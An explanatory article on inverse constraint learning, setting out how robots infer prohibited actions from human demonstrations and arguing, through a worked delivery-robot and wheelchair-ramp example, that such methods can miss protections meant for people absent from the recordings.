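# Learning prohibited actions from demonstrations and the risk of encoding only majority norms

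## Prohibitions, demonstrations and the people they concern

Inverse constraint learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn which actions are off limits by examining how people or other systems carry out a task. An engineer supplies recordings of the task and an assumption about what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. The algorithm looks for actions that would have served that purpose but that no demonstrator took, and marks them as prohibited, so the engineer doesn't have to write the prohibitions down. Much of the literature calls this inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It is usually tested on robotics and driving tasks.

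The prohibitions a system learns from demonstrations depend on whose behavior was recorded. Some prohibitions exist for the sake of people who seldom or never appear in the recordings, and the people who do appear may have no reason to follow those prohibitions or may not know they exist. A system that learns from such recordings can end up with only the majority's norms.

### States, rewards and forbidden sets

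Researchers in this field describe tasks with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices. At each step the agent (the person or system choosing) is in some state, which for a car might be its position and speed. The agent takes an action, such as braking, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and the agent tries to maximize the total, often with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action available in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, and the demonstrator is the person or system whose behavior it records.

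Rewards alone are an awkward way to express a prohibition, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. The constrained Markov decision process therefore adds a second quantity, a cost, and puts a ceiling on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's problem in essence like this:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

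Here r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s at step t, γ is the factor that discounts later rewards and costs, and E is the average over the trajectories that the policy might produce. Setting the ceiling ε to the lowest possible cost, normally zero, makes the constraint hard, so the agent may never violate it, whatever the reward. A higher ceiling makes the constraint soft, so it limits violation on average and tolerates an occasional costly trajectory if others make up for it.

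In the simplest case of hard constraints, the cost function reduces to a list of what is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that must not occur. They remove those actions from the agent's options in each state, and the agent does the best it can with the rest. A constraint can rule out a state, an action, or any pair that has some feature. Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit rules out anything above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine cannot exceed 4 m/s². The model represents both restrictions in the same way, although one is legal and the other physical. A recording of the car would show that it stayed within both limits, but not the reason for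 either.

### Copying, inferring rewards, inferring constraints

The most direct use of demonstrations is to copy them. In behavioral cloning, a program learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, as it might learn to label photographs. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe large-scale robot control as relying mainly on cloning and other forms of imitation. The known weakness of cloning is that errors can cascade. A small mistake takes the robot somewhere no demonstrator went, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger mistake. Liu and colleagues add that a copied policy is hard to move to an environment that behaves differently from the one where the robot learned it.

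A second approach is to infer the demonstrator's goal. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it to Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed behavior is optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so. Far too many reward functions meet this condition. If the reward is zero everywhere, for instance, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward fits any behavior. For some purposes this hardly matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

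Inverse constraint learning instead takes the reward as known and infers the constraint that the demonstrator respected while pursuing it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) draws this contrast. The assumed reward is called the nominal reward and is usually something simple, such as reaching the destination quickly.

One reason to hold the reward fixed is that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behavior, so a learner that has to infer both has little to go on. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) makes a related point about treating a prohibition as a penalty inside the reward, which makes it unclear whether the demonstrator took a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour was better for the task. Fixing the reward removes that ambiguity, but if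 the nominal reward overrates something that demonstrators simply do not want, their lack of interest will look like obedience to a rule. Some ambiguity also remains. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) observes that a learner has no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

### Why anyone would want to learn a prohibition

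Prohibitions are hard to list. Kim and colleagues imagine asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would not think to tell the friend to leave your plates unbroken, and for the same reason you would probably forget to tell a robot. Other rules come to mind easily but are hard to write as exact functions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that should avoid terrain that would flip it over. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) cites the difficulty of engineering constraints by hand as the reason to learn them in driving and warehouse work, though it tests its method only in simulation, as is still common in the field.

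The other attraction of a prohibition is that it can carry over to new tasks where a penalty may not. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes to the same goal. The short route earns 10 and passes through a certain spot, while the longer one earns 9 and avoids it. The demonstrators always take the longer route. A learner could conclude that the spot is off limits, or that passing through it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers the short route's value to 8.5. Either conclusion reproduces the behavior. Suppose that in a new setting the longer route earns only 8. The agent that learned the penalty then takes the short route, because 8.5 is more than 8, while the agent that learned the prohibition still avoids the spot.

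This rigidity is desirable for a car that must never hit anyone, but it also preserves mistakes. If the learner infers a false prohibition or misses a real one, the agent carries the error into the next task. Even a correctly inferred constraint may not transfer to a different vehicle. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the method recovers the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure, a larger set than the failures themselves. For a car approaching a tree, that set includes positions and speeds at which it is too late to brake. A truck with a longer stopping distance has a larger set of such states, so a constraint learned from the car would not keep the truck safe.

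*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to driving, using drone recordings of real traffic at intersections, on highways and at roundabouts. The system learns a score for each small change in a vehicle's state, low when human drivers commonly make such a change and higher when they do not. It then plans routes whose scores stay under a threshold. The researchers report that the planned routes never violated the learned constraint. But a violation means exceeding the threshold that the system itself learned and that its planner enforces, so the result measures how closely the planner keeps to the conduct of the recorded drivers. The drivers' tracks alone cannot show whether a cyclist beside them would have liked more room.

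### Three roles

The cyclist and the driver relate to the system differently. We can distinguish three roles: the demonstrator, whose behavior the system learns from; the person for whose sake a prohibition exists; and the person who later has to live with the system, whether or not they bought it, trained it or agreed to it.

In a kitchen, the owner of the plates may also be the person who shows the robot how to clear the table, benefits if it breaks nothing, and lives with it afterwards. In public spaces, these roles fall to different people. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) reports that DoorDash and Uber Eats have launched robot deliveries on sidewalks in Los Angeles, Miami and Jersey City, among other places. Most people who meet such a robot have ordered nothing from it. The field study *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that pedestrians typically stepped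 aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot kept its course. One shop owner, who may have neither demonstrated tasks to the robot nor benefited from it, recalled standing in front of one and getting honked at.

In what follows, a protection is a constraint on some people's actions that exists for the sake of others, and the affected group is the people it serves. The demonstrators may or may not include members of the affected group. Researchers tend to obscure this distinction by calling demonstrators "experts" and usually assuming that they satisfy whatever constraints really apply. A courier, for example, can be an expert at delivering parcels and know nothing about wheelchair access.

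Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, made a version of this complaint about inverse reinforcement learning. In their thought experiment, an agent can pay 30 dollars for a trinket that is worth 60 to it, or steal it. If the chance of getting caught or the punishment is small enough, the agent learns to steal, and a second agent that learns from the first will steal as well. The example is about rewards, but it applies directly to constraints. The rule against theft protects the shopkeeper, who gives no demonstrations, so if every shopper steals, the demonstrations contain no evidence of the rule.

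Even considerate demonstrators may fail to represent people who are absent. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, studied attitudes to AI in welfare systems, where faster decisions may be less accurate. Welfare claimants could be more averse to the technology than other people, and non-claimants could misjudge what claimants wanted. The study measured stated preferences, and a courier's conduct on the street might be better or worse than the courier's guesses about other people. Still, the finding suggests that goodwill is a poor substitute for knowing what the affected group needs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) likewise lists who the stakeholders are and which humans should give feedback as separate questions.

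Demonstrations provide evidence of what share of demonstrators observe a protection, but no direct evidence of how badly the affected group fares when people ignore it. If the group makes up a large part of the demonstrators, the share will often be higher where the harm would be greater, since people tend to observe protections they need themselves. If its members are few or absent, the share depends on other people's courtesy, training and fear of fines, and it may be close to zero even for a protection on which someone's safety depends.

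A missed protection is a constraint that should hold but that the learner does not infer. The opposite error is a false prohibition, in which the learner forbids something permissible, perhaps because only a minority ever had occasion to do it. Both errors can occur when the learner pools demonstrations, treating recordings of different people as if they all came from a single kind of demonstrator.

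### An illustration: one hundred courier stops

An invented example illustrates the worry with numbers. A delivery robot has to learn where to wait outside a building from 100 recorded courier stops, one per courier. It can wait in three places: on a wheelchair ramp, in front of a fire exit, or in a marked bay. This is about as small as a Markov decision process can get, with one state (arrival at the building), three actions, and trajectories that consist of a single choice.

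The ramp and the exit are more convenient than the bay, with nominal rewards of about 1.39 each against 0.69 for the bay. Couriers do not always pick the most convenient place, so the example uses the standard assumption, also used by Scobee and Sastry, that the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to its reward. This number is the place's weight, which is 4 for the ramp, 4 for the exit and 2 for the bay. A courier who regarded all three as open would therefore choose the ramp, the exit and the bay with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent.

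No courier does regard all three as open, because everyone avoids the fire exit. Ninety of the couriers give the ramp no thought. They choose between ramp and bay in the ratio of 4 to 2, which puts 60 of them on the ramp and 30 in the bay. The other ten keep the ramp clear as well and have only the bay left. (Real couriers would scatter around these averages; the example takes the averages as exact.)

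| Couriers | Stops on the ramp | Stops at the fire exit | Stops in the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 who avoid only the exit | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 who avoid the exit and the ramp | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The record as the robot receives it | 60 | 0 | 40 |

None of the couriers uses a wheelchair, which matters because some people need curb ramps much more than others. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) found that even among people who use mobility aids, those who walk with a cane had less trouble with missing curb ramps than those who use wheelchairs or scooters. A courier carrying a parcel on foot may not notice a ramp at all. But a robot parked on a ramp has the same effect on a wheelchair user as a missing ramp until the robot moves.

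The robot receives only the bottom row of the table. Ten of the forty stops in the bay were acts of consideration, but all forty look the same in the record. A learner that pools them with the sixty stops on the ramp will fail to protect the ramp.

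## How a prohibition is inferred from what demonstrators avoid

Suppose the delivery robot learned only from the ten stops made by couriers who keep both the fire exit and the ramp clear. All ten stops were in the marked bay, the least convenient of the three places. Anyone watching would suspect that something kept the couriers away from the other two. Scobee and Sastry turned this inference into a calculation, and much of the later work builds on their formulation, including *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

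One reason to learn from successful demonstrations, given in Scobee's *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that careful demonstrators can reveal a limit without anyone having to cross it. An earlier method that Scobee helped develop learned what people considered safe by asking them about a robot as it performed a task, and it gained information only when the robot was already doing something that looked unsafe.

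### Better routes that nobody took

An older form of the idea doesn't use probabilities. Chou and colleagues assume that the learner knows what quantity the demonstrator is trying to minimize, how the vehicle can move, and where it has to start and finish. If the demonstrator took the best route available, then any route that scores lower on that quantity and meets the requirements on movement and endpoints must break a rule the learner doesn't know about.

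Their algorithm randomly samples routes that score better than the demonstration on the task's objective. It divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell a demonstration crossed is safe and every better-scoring route crosses at least one unsafe cell. If a better-scoring route is long, the unsafe cell is hard to locate because it could be anywhere along the route. The algorithm therefore also samples routes that differ from the demonstration at only a few points. If only one point differs, that point must be in an unsafe cell.

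A grid of 25 cells has about 34 million possible sets of unsafe cells. Four demonstrations, used only as proof that the cells they cross are safe, reduce these to 256. Also considering the shorter routes that the demonstrators avoided leaves three. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot tell these three apart, because no task on this grid has a shorter path that crosses one of the two doubtful cells but not the other. Chou and colleagues also point out that when demonstrators minimize distance, a straight stretch of a demonstration yields no shorter routes, even if it runs alongside a forbidden area the whole way.

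Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this reasoning for an expert whose route is the best that the rules allow. Any deviation that earns a higher reward, counting what the expert could still legally earn afterwards, must break a rule somewhere. Otherwise, the deviation followed by its best legal continuation would be a better legal route than the expert's, which is already the best. Their method makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results with a learned model of the system, and treats those with higher reward as examples of forbidden behavior. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method averaged 0.425, although it also had recordings that could include violations.

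Real demonstrators are rarely this efficient. If a courier stopped in the bay on a whim, the learner would take the stop as proof that the ramp and the exit were both off limits. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues allowed for some inefficiency. They treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it was more than 10 percent better than the human driver's route, measured by the quantity the driver was assumed to minimize. Routes with a smaller advantage got a lower probability of being unsafe. This method requires a guess about how inefficient people are. It also leaves open which of several possible unsafe sets the learner should prefer, a question Scobee and Sastry set out to answer.

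### The probability of a record

Their method uses a model of imperfect behavior from Ziebart et al. (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who developed it for noisy recordings of real driving. This is the maximum entropy model. The courier example applied it to single choices, and it takes the same form for whole trajectories:

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z if ξ breaks no constraint, and 0 otherwise

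Here ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its total reward. As before, e^R(ξ) is the trajectory's weight, and Z is the sum of the weights of all permitted trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The full model multiplies the reward by a number β that describes how consistently people pursue it. When β is zero, they act at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the permitted trajectory with the highest reward. Scobee and Sastry include β in the reward, so the nominal reward assumes both what the demonstrators want and how reliably they pursue it.

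The formula is exact only if the outcome of every action is certain. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to systems where outcomes depend partly on chance.

Adding a constraint C sets the weight of some trajectories to zero. The total shrinks from Z to Z(C), and every trajectory that remains becomes more probable in the same proportion. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the whole record D is

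P(D | C) = [e^R(ξ₁) × … × e^R(ξ_N)] / Z(C)^N

as long as no demonstration violates C. If even one does, the probability is zero and the learner has to drop that constraint, which causes trouble once different people's demonstrations are pooled.

The top of the fraction is the same whatever the constraint. If the learner considers all candidate constraints equally plausible beforehand, the best one is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C), among those that no demonstration violates. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, put this in a convenient form. Let Φ be the probability that a demonstrator who did not observe the constraint would violate it. Then

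Z(C) = Z × (1 − Φ)

and the smallest total goes with the largest Φ. This gives the rule at the center of the method: choose the constraint that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without removing any demonstration.

Adding the constraint raises each demonstration's log-probability by −ln(1 − Φ), which we can call the gain. The gain is large if people without the constraint would often have done what it forbids, and close to zero if they would hardly ever have done it.

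### Adding one prohibition at a time

The constraint that removes the most probability is too broad, because it forbids everything the demonstrators happened not to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore restrict the learner to simple candidates, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. The algorithm starts with no constraints. For each candidate, it calculates the share of trajectories that would violate it at least once, so a path that crosses the same cell three times counts once. It excludes candidates that any demonstration violates and adopts the remaining one with the largest share. Then it recalculates the shares with that constraint in force and picks again.

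A greedy algorithm picks the best candidate at each step without looking ahead. It can miss the best combination, but searching every combination quickly becomes impractical. Scobee and Sastry prove that two greedy picks remove at least 75 percent of the probability that the best possible pair would remove, and that for longer lists the guarantee never falls below about 63 percent.

Candidate prohibitions on states, actions and features are all scored on the same scale, and the choice among them can affect what the robot does elsewhere. Suppose the ground has yellow stripes in front of the fire exit and on the ramp, but not in the bay, and the engineer includes stripes among the candidate features. Forbidding striped ground rules out both convenient places at once, so it scores higher than forbidding either one alone. At the next building, the robot would keep off the stripes and might park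 on an unstriped ramp. Stocking and colleagues note a related problem with candidates that cover regions of different sizes. A larger region can account for more of a demonstrator's imperfections, which gives it an advantage unrelated to whether it is really off limits. They recommend candidates of equal size.

The algorithm stops when the best remaining candidate constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded behavior and the model's predictions by no more than a fixed threshold. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Scobee and Sastry chose it because, unlike the probability of the whole record, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. For a constraint that no demonstration violates, the reduction is exactly the gain, −ln(1 − Φ).

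The main results use a threshold of 0.1, which the gain exceeds only if Φ exceeds about 9.5 percent. The learner therefore adopts a prohibition only if its current model predicts that at least about one trajectory in ten would otherwise break it.

### Ten careful couriers

The ramp has a weight of 4, the exit 4 and the bay 2, for a total of 10. The learner cannot forbid the bay, because the couriers stopped there. The ramp and the exit each account for 40 percent of the total weight in the unconstrained model, so they tie, and it makes no difference which one the learner picks first.

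| Step | Total weight | Gain per demonstration | Probability of ten stops in the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 10 | – | about 1 in 10 million |
| Forbid the exit (or the ramp) | 6 | ln(10/6) = 0.51 | about 1 in 59,000 |
| Forbid the other as well | 2 | ln(6/2) = 1.10 | 1 |

Both gains are well above 0.1, so the learner adopts both prohibitions. The second gain is larger, although both prohibitions remove the same weight, because 4 is a larger share of 6 than of 10. Only the bay is left, so the model now predicts exactly what the couriers did. The robot has learned to keep the ramp clear from ten people who did so, without being told what a ramp is for.

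A single courier's stop in the bay would have led to the same two prohibitions, because the gains are averages per demonstration and would still be 0.51 and 1.10. But a courier who considered all three places open would also choose the bay one time in five. If the robot recorded only that stop, it would learn two rules that the courier had never followed. The threshold does not prevent this, because it applies to the average gain from a constraint, regardless of how many demonstrations support it.

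The missing information is the chance that people who do not observe a constraint would all comply with it by luck. For N demonstrations this is (1 − Φ)^N. Stocking and colleagues use it to calculate how confident the learner should be in a constraint, in the simple case where there is at most one:

P(C | N clean demonstrations) = p / [p + (1 − Φ)^N × (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the learner gave the constraint beforehand. (The published formula has a minus sign where Bayes' rule requires a plus.) Suppose the learner starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a spot is off limits, and that 40 percent of unconstrained couriers would have used it. One courier who goes elsewhere raises the 10 percent to 16. After ten such couriers it is 95 percent.

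### A grid and sixteen walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested their algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. An agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and the nominal reward favored short routes. The true constraints ruled out certain cells, an action and a feature of the terrain. They generated 100 demonstrations from the maximum entropy model with these constraints in force, so the demonstrations matched the algorithm's assumptions about how demonstrators behave.

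The algorithm picked a feature constraint first, then an action, then states, and all of these were real constraints. It missed the true model's prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left, although no demonstration contained that move. The goal was on the bottom row to the right, so the move took the agent away from it. Demonstrators would rarely have made the move even if it had been allowed, so its absence was unsurprising and gave the algorithm little reason to infer a prohibition.

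Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. The model inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower, and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could match the recordings closely even though many of its constraints were wrong. They judged a threshold of 0.1 to be a good compromise. They could count the false constraints because they knew the true constraints on the grid, but an engineer working with recordings of real couriers would not know the true constraints.

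In the second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. They estimated the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, rather than guessing it as before. These recordings gave the learner good evidence of where people would have walked if nothing had been in the way.

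The algorithm correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, because once those were off limits, the model no longer predicted that anyone would reach the rest. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold could have filled in the rest of the obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it might also have added more spurious cells.

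Luck could account for some of the open cells marked as prohibited. About 9.5 percent of people would normally cross an open cell right at the threshold. If each of the sixteen volunteers walked once, the chance that all of them would miss that cell is about 20 percent, and there were many cells to miss. With 100 walkers, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. But more walkers would not help if people were keeping well away from the obstacle. They would consistently avoid some open cells, and the learner would mark those cells as prohibited with growing confidence.

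An obstacle is also easy to learn about because everyone can see it and has a selfish reason to walk around it. The experiment therefore supports the inference for a physical limit that binds every demonstrator, but less so for rules that people follow for someone else's sake. The "before" recordings would be much harder to get for those rules, because researchers can remove an obstacle from a room but would struggle to find a street where couriers had never heard that ramps should stay clear.

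### No temptation, no evidence

The diagonal move on the grid illustrates a general limit. Avoidance of an action is evidence of a prohibition only if the nominal reward predicts that people would otherwise take it. A constraint then explains why they never do. If the nominal reward already predicts that they won't take the action, their avoidance is not evidence of a prohibition, however firmly they would have refused.

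The evidence for a prohibition can disappear abruptly when the prohibited choice becomes inconvenient. If the ramp in the example of the ten careful couriers were on the far side of the building, stopping there would be so inconvenient that its weight would fall from 4 to 0.2. The couriers would be as considerate as before and would still stop in the bay every time. The learner would forbid the exit first, leaving a total weight of 2.2. Forbidding the ramp would then reduce the total to 2, for a gain of ln(2.2/2), or 0.095. This is just under the threshold, so the learner would leave the ramp open to the robot.

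Recording more couriers would not change this result, because the gain per demonstration would still be 0.095. Under the confidence formula, more demonstrations do raise confidence, but slowly when temptation is weak. If only 1 percent of unconstrained people would have done something, ten clean demonstrations raise a 10 percent suspicion that it is prohibited to about 11 percent, and a hundred raise it to 23 percent. Lowering the threshold would add the ramp back to the inferred prohibitions, along with other things that couriers had avoided by chance.

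The omission does little harm in the original task, because a robot with the couriers' preferences would seldom stop on the distant ramp anyway. It becomes a problem when the robot moves to a building where the ramp is beside the door, or when the places convenient for the robot differ from those convenient for a courier. A courier on foot can step over a curb, but for a wheeled robot that can't, the ramp might be the best place to wait. The robot's recordings would come from people who had never had a reason to wait there.

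More varied tasks can supply some of the missing evidence. If some demonstrators on the grid had been heading for the upper-left corner, the forbidden diagonal would have been their most direct move, so its absence would have suggested a prohibition. Qadri and colleagues make a similar point about their proof, which assumes that the expert has some chance of visiting every safe state. Few real experts do, but demonstrations of many different tasks together reach more of those states. Some errors remained even with about 200 combinations of start and goal in a simple simulation, and they attribute these to states that the experts had seldom visited.

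Varied demonstrations help only if they include situations in which breaking the rule would benefit the demonstrator. For the ramp, the engineer needs to record careful couriers at buildings where it is the easiest place to stop. The engineer also has to set the nominal reward accurately for those buildings. If it undervalues the ramp's convenience, the learner will infer that the couriers had no wish to stop there, when in fact they were holding back.

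## Neural, soft and probabilistic versions of the inference

Testing candidate prohibitions one at a time is feasible on a small grid or a floor divided into squares, but not for a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 113 numbers, because no list could cover everything the robot might do. The test is also strict, because a single violation in the demonstrations rules a candidate out. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would handle constraints that demonstrators generally, but not always, respect. Later researchers first removed the need for a list and then relaxed the test.

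### A score instead of a list

The method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list with a neural network that gives every combination of state and action a score ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permissible). The score of a whole trajectory, ζ(ξ), is the product of the scores along the way, so a single forbidden step brings it down to zero. In the maximum entropy model, this score takes the place of the yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory breaks a constraint. Training looks for the network that maximizes

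average over demonstrations of [R(ξ) + ln ζ(ξ)] − ln Σ e^R(ξ) ζ(ξ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. This is the log-probability of the record, per demonstration, as in Scobee and Sastry's method. The only change is that each trajectory now counts toward the total weight in proportion to its score.

The sum has too many terms to calculate, so the method estimates its effect by sampling. It trains a policy to maximize reward within what the network currently permits. Then it raises the network's scores for the demonstrators' behavior, lowers them for the policy's behavior, and trains the policy again. A regularization term pulls scores back toward 1 so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

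With the ten careful couriers, the network might start by scoring all three waiting places at 1. The policy then stops on the ramp 40 percent of the time and the couriers never do, so the ramp's score falls. Once the ramp and the fire exit are both down to 0.1, the model predicts a stop on the ramp only 14 percent of the time, and the push to lower its score is about a third as strong as it was. If neither the policy nor the demonstrators visit a place, nothing pushes its score up or down, and the score depends on how the network generalizes from similar states. The network can give a low score to something a demonstrator did, but the logarithm keeps some of the old strictness because a score of exactly zero would make the objective minus infinity.

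In the main experiments, a four-legged robot and a two-legged one earned reward for covering distance. Going backward was easier than going forward, but a hidden rule forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start. The method matched the expert that knew the rule, and so did a comparison method adapted from imitation learning. The researchers then gave the learned constraints to two other robots, one of which was the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only the constraint from the new method let these robots perform at the expert's level. The constraints from the comparison methods were so broad that the robots broke no rules but earned even less than robots that ignored the rule. The second robot shared little with the four-legged one except having a position, so the researchers retrained the network on position alone for that transfer. They knew that the rule was about position,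 but an engineer working with real recordings might not know this.

### Allowing some violations

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that every demonstration satisfy the constraints. Its method learns soft constraints, which need to hold only on average across demonstrations. Under a soft limit of 3 units of energy, for example, some trajectories may use 4 units if others use 2. This suits systems with noisy sensors or unpredictable dynamics, where even a careful demonstrator cannot rule out violations.

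Their method alternates between two problems. It first finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost under the ceiling ε, and adds that policy to a collection Π. Then it looks for a new cost function:

maximize over c the smallest J(π, c) among policies π in Π, subject to J(demonstrators, c) ≤ ε

Here J is the average total cost. The new cost function makes the lowest J among the policies in the collection as high as possible, while keeping the demonstrators' J within the ceiling. The ceiling can be any fixed number, because scaling the costs and the ceiling together changes nothing. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a policy that produces the demonstrators' trajectories if only one policy earns the demonstrators' reward. The version they run treats the collection as a weighted mixture of policies, which is easier to compute but loses this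 guarantee.

In two grid worlds and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole, the mean squared error between the learned and true costs ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, against 0.11 to 0.27 for the earlier neural method. The researchers suspect that the earlier method had only been tested on very simple constraints before, or that it needed more careful tuning for each task. On recordings of real highway traffic, where the true constraint is unknown, the earlier method gave high costs to more of the situations the drivers had been in than the newer method did.

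Learning a norm as a soft constraint can weaken the protection it gives. Suppose a courier keeps a ramp clear on nine deliveries out of ten and stops on it on the tenth, when it is raining hard and the street is empty. A learner of hard constraints would conclude from these exceptions that stopping on the ramp is allowed. A learner of soft constraints can assign a cost of 1 to each stop on the ramp and limit the average cost per delivery to 0.1. But unless the cost function also takes account of the rain and the empty street, the robot can stop on the ramp during any tenth of its deliveries. It will choose the ones where it gains most from doing so, perhaps at the busiest hour, and a wheelchair user who arrives then is not helped by the ramp having been clear during the other nine. The same average would also fit nine couriers who never stop on the ramp and one who always does.

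Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward and learn a single constraint function, and they leave demonstrations from multiple experts to future work. They expect that if the demonstrators performed poorly, the method would infer nonexistent constraints that make the poor performance optimal.

### How sure the learner is

Bayesian methods return a probability distribution over possible constraints, so their output reflects whether a constraint was learned from three recordings or three hundred. They start with a prior distribution and update it with the demonstrations, much as the confidence formula did for a single constraint. The demonstrations can vary in quality. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses groups of demonstrations ranked from better to worse to infer constraints of different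 severity.

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier Bayesian methods reduced the distribution to its mean, which discards information about confidence. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level, and the learner returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. In their running example of a driver changing lanes, the score φ of a maneuver is the fraction of people who would judge it safe, and the learner keeps a distribution over what that fraction might be. At 90 percent confidence, it uses the value that the true fraction has a 90 percent chance of reaching or exceeding.

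Suppose the learner estimates that 90 percent of people would accept a maneuver. If little evidence supports that estimate (a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1), the lower bound at 90 percent confidence is only 77 percent. With ten times the evidence (parameters 90 and 10), the bound rises to 86 percent. A learner that used the mean would treat the two cases alike. This one uses the lower bound, so it becomes less strict as demonstrations accumulate.

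An engineer can use the same mechanism to decide whether to collect more data. If the robot can't earn an acceptable reward under a constraint that meets the confidence level, the engineer records more demonstrations and tries again. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations and a confidence level of 80 percent. The rate of violations eventually fell below 20 percent in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. In another test they used 150 demonstrations and raised the confidence level from 30 to 90 percent, which reduced both violations and reward.

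*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) fits a distribution over possible constraint functions and uses samples from it to choose which demonstrations to request next. This could help the engineer who needs recordings of careful couriers at buildings where the ramp is the easiest place to stop, provided the learner is already uncertain whether stopping on the ramp is prohibited.

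The stated confidence accounts for the error of having seen too few demonstrations, but not for the error of having recorded the wrong people. In the lane-change example, φ stands for what people would judge safe, but the learner estimates it from demonstrations assumed to be safe, without collecting anyone's judgment. If all the demonstrators are drivers, more recordings of drivers raise the stated confidence, whatever cyclists think. Even an accurate φ of 0.95 does not show whether the 5 percent who object are the people the maneuver endangers.

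### Where failure becomes unavoidable

Qadri and colleagues proved that the method recovers a larger set than the failures alone. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube, and it consists of the failures and the states from which failure is inevitable. A driver who enters the tube will inevitably hit a tree, and the trees are themselves part of the tube, so a rule against hitting trees and a rule against entering the tube allow exactly the same best routes. No number of safe demonstrations can therefore show which rule the driver was following.

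The rest of their proof shows that an ideal learner settles on the larger set. The learner first drives without any constraint and then compares its own driving with the expert's, scoring each state s by

c(s) = ln[ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The learner's policy is random enough to reach every state sometimes, while the expert reaches every state except those in the tube. The score is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

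To test whether this held for an imperfect learner, they simulated two cars avoiding a round obstacle and ran the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues on demonstrations from each. One car had about twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. The set learned from the more agile car was close to the obstacle itself. The set learned from the less agile car was noticeably larger and resembled the tube that a numerical solver had calculated from the obstacle's true position. Qadri and colleagues suggest that other researchers mistook the learned set for the true failure set because those researchers commonly worked with agile systems, for which the two sets are nearly the same.

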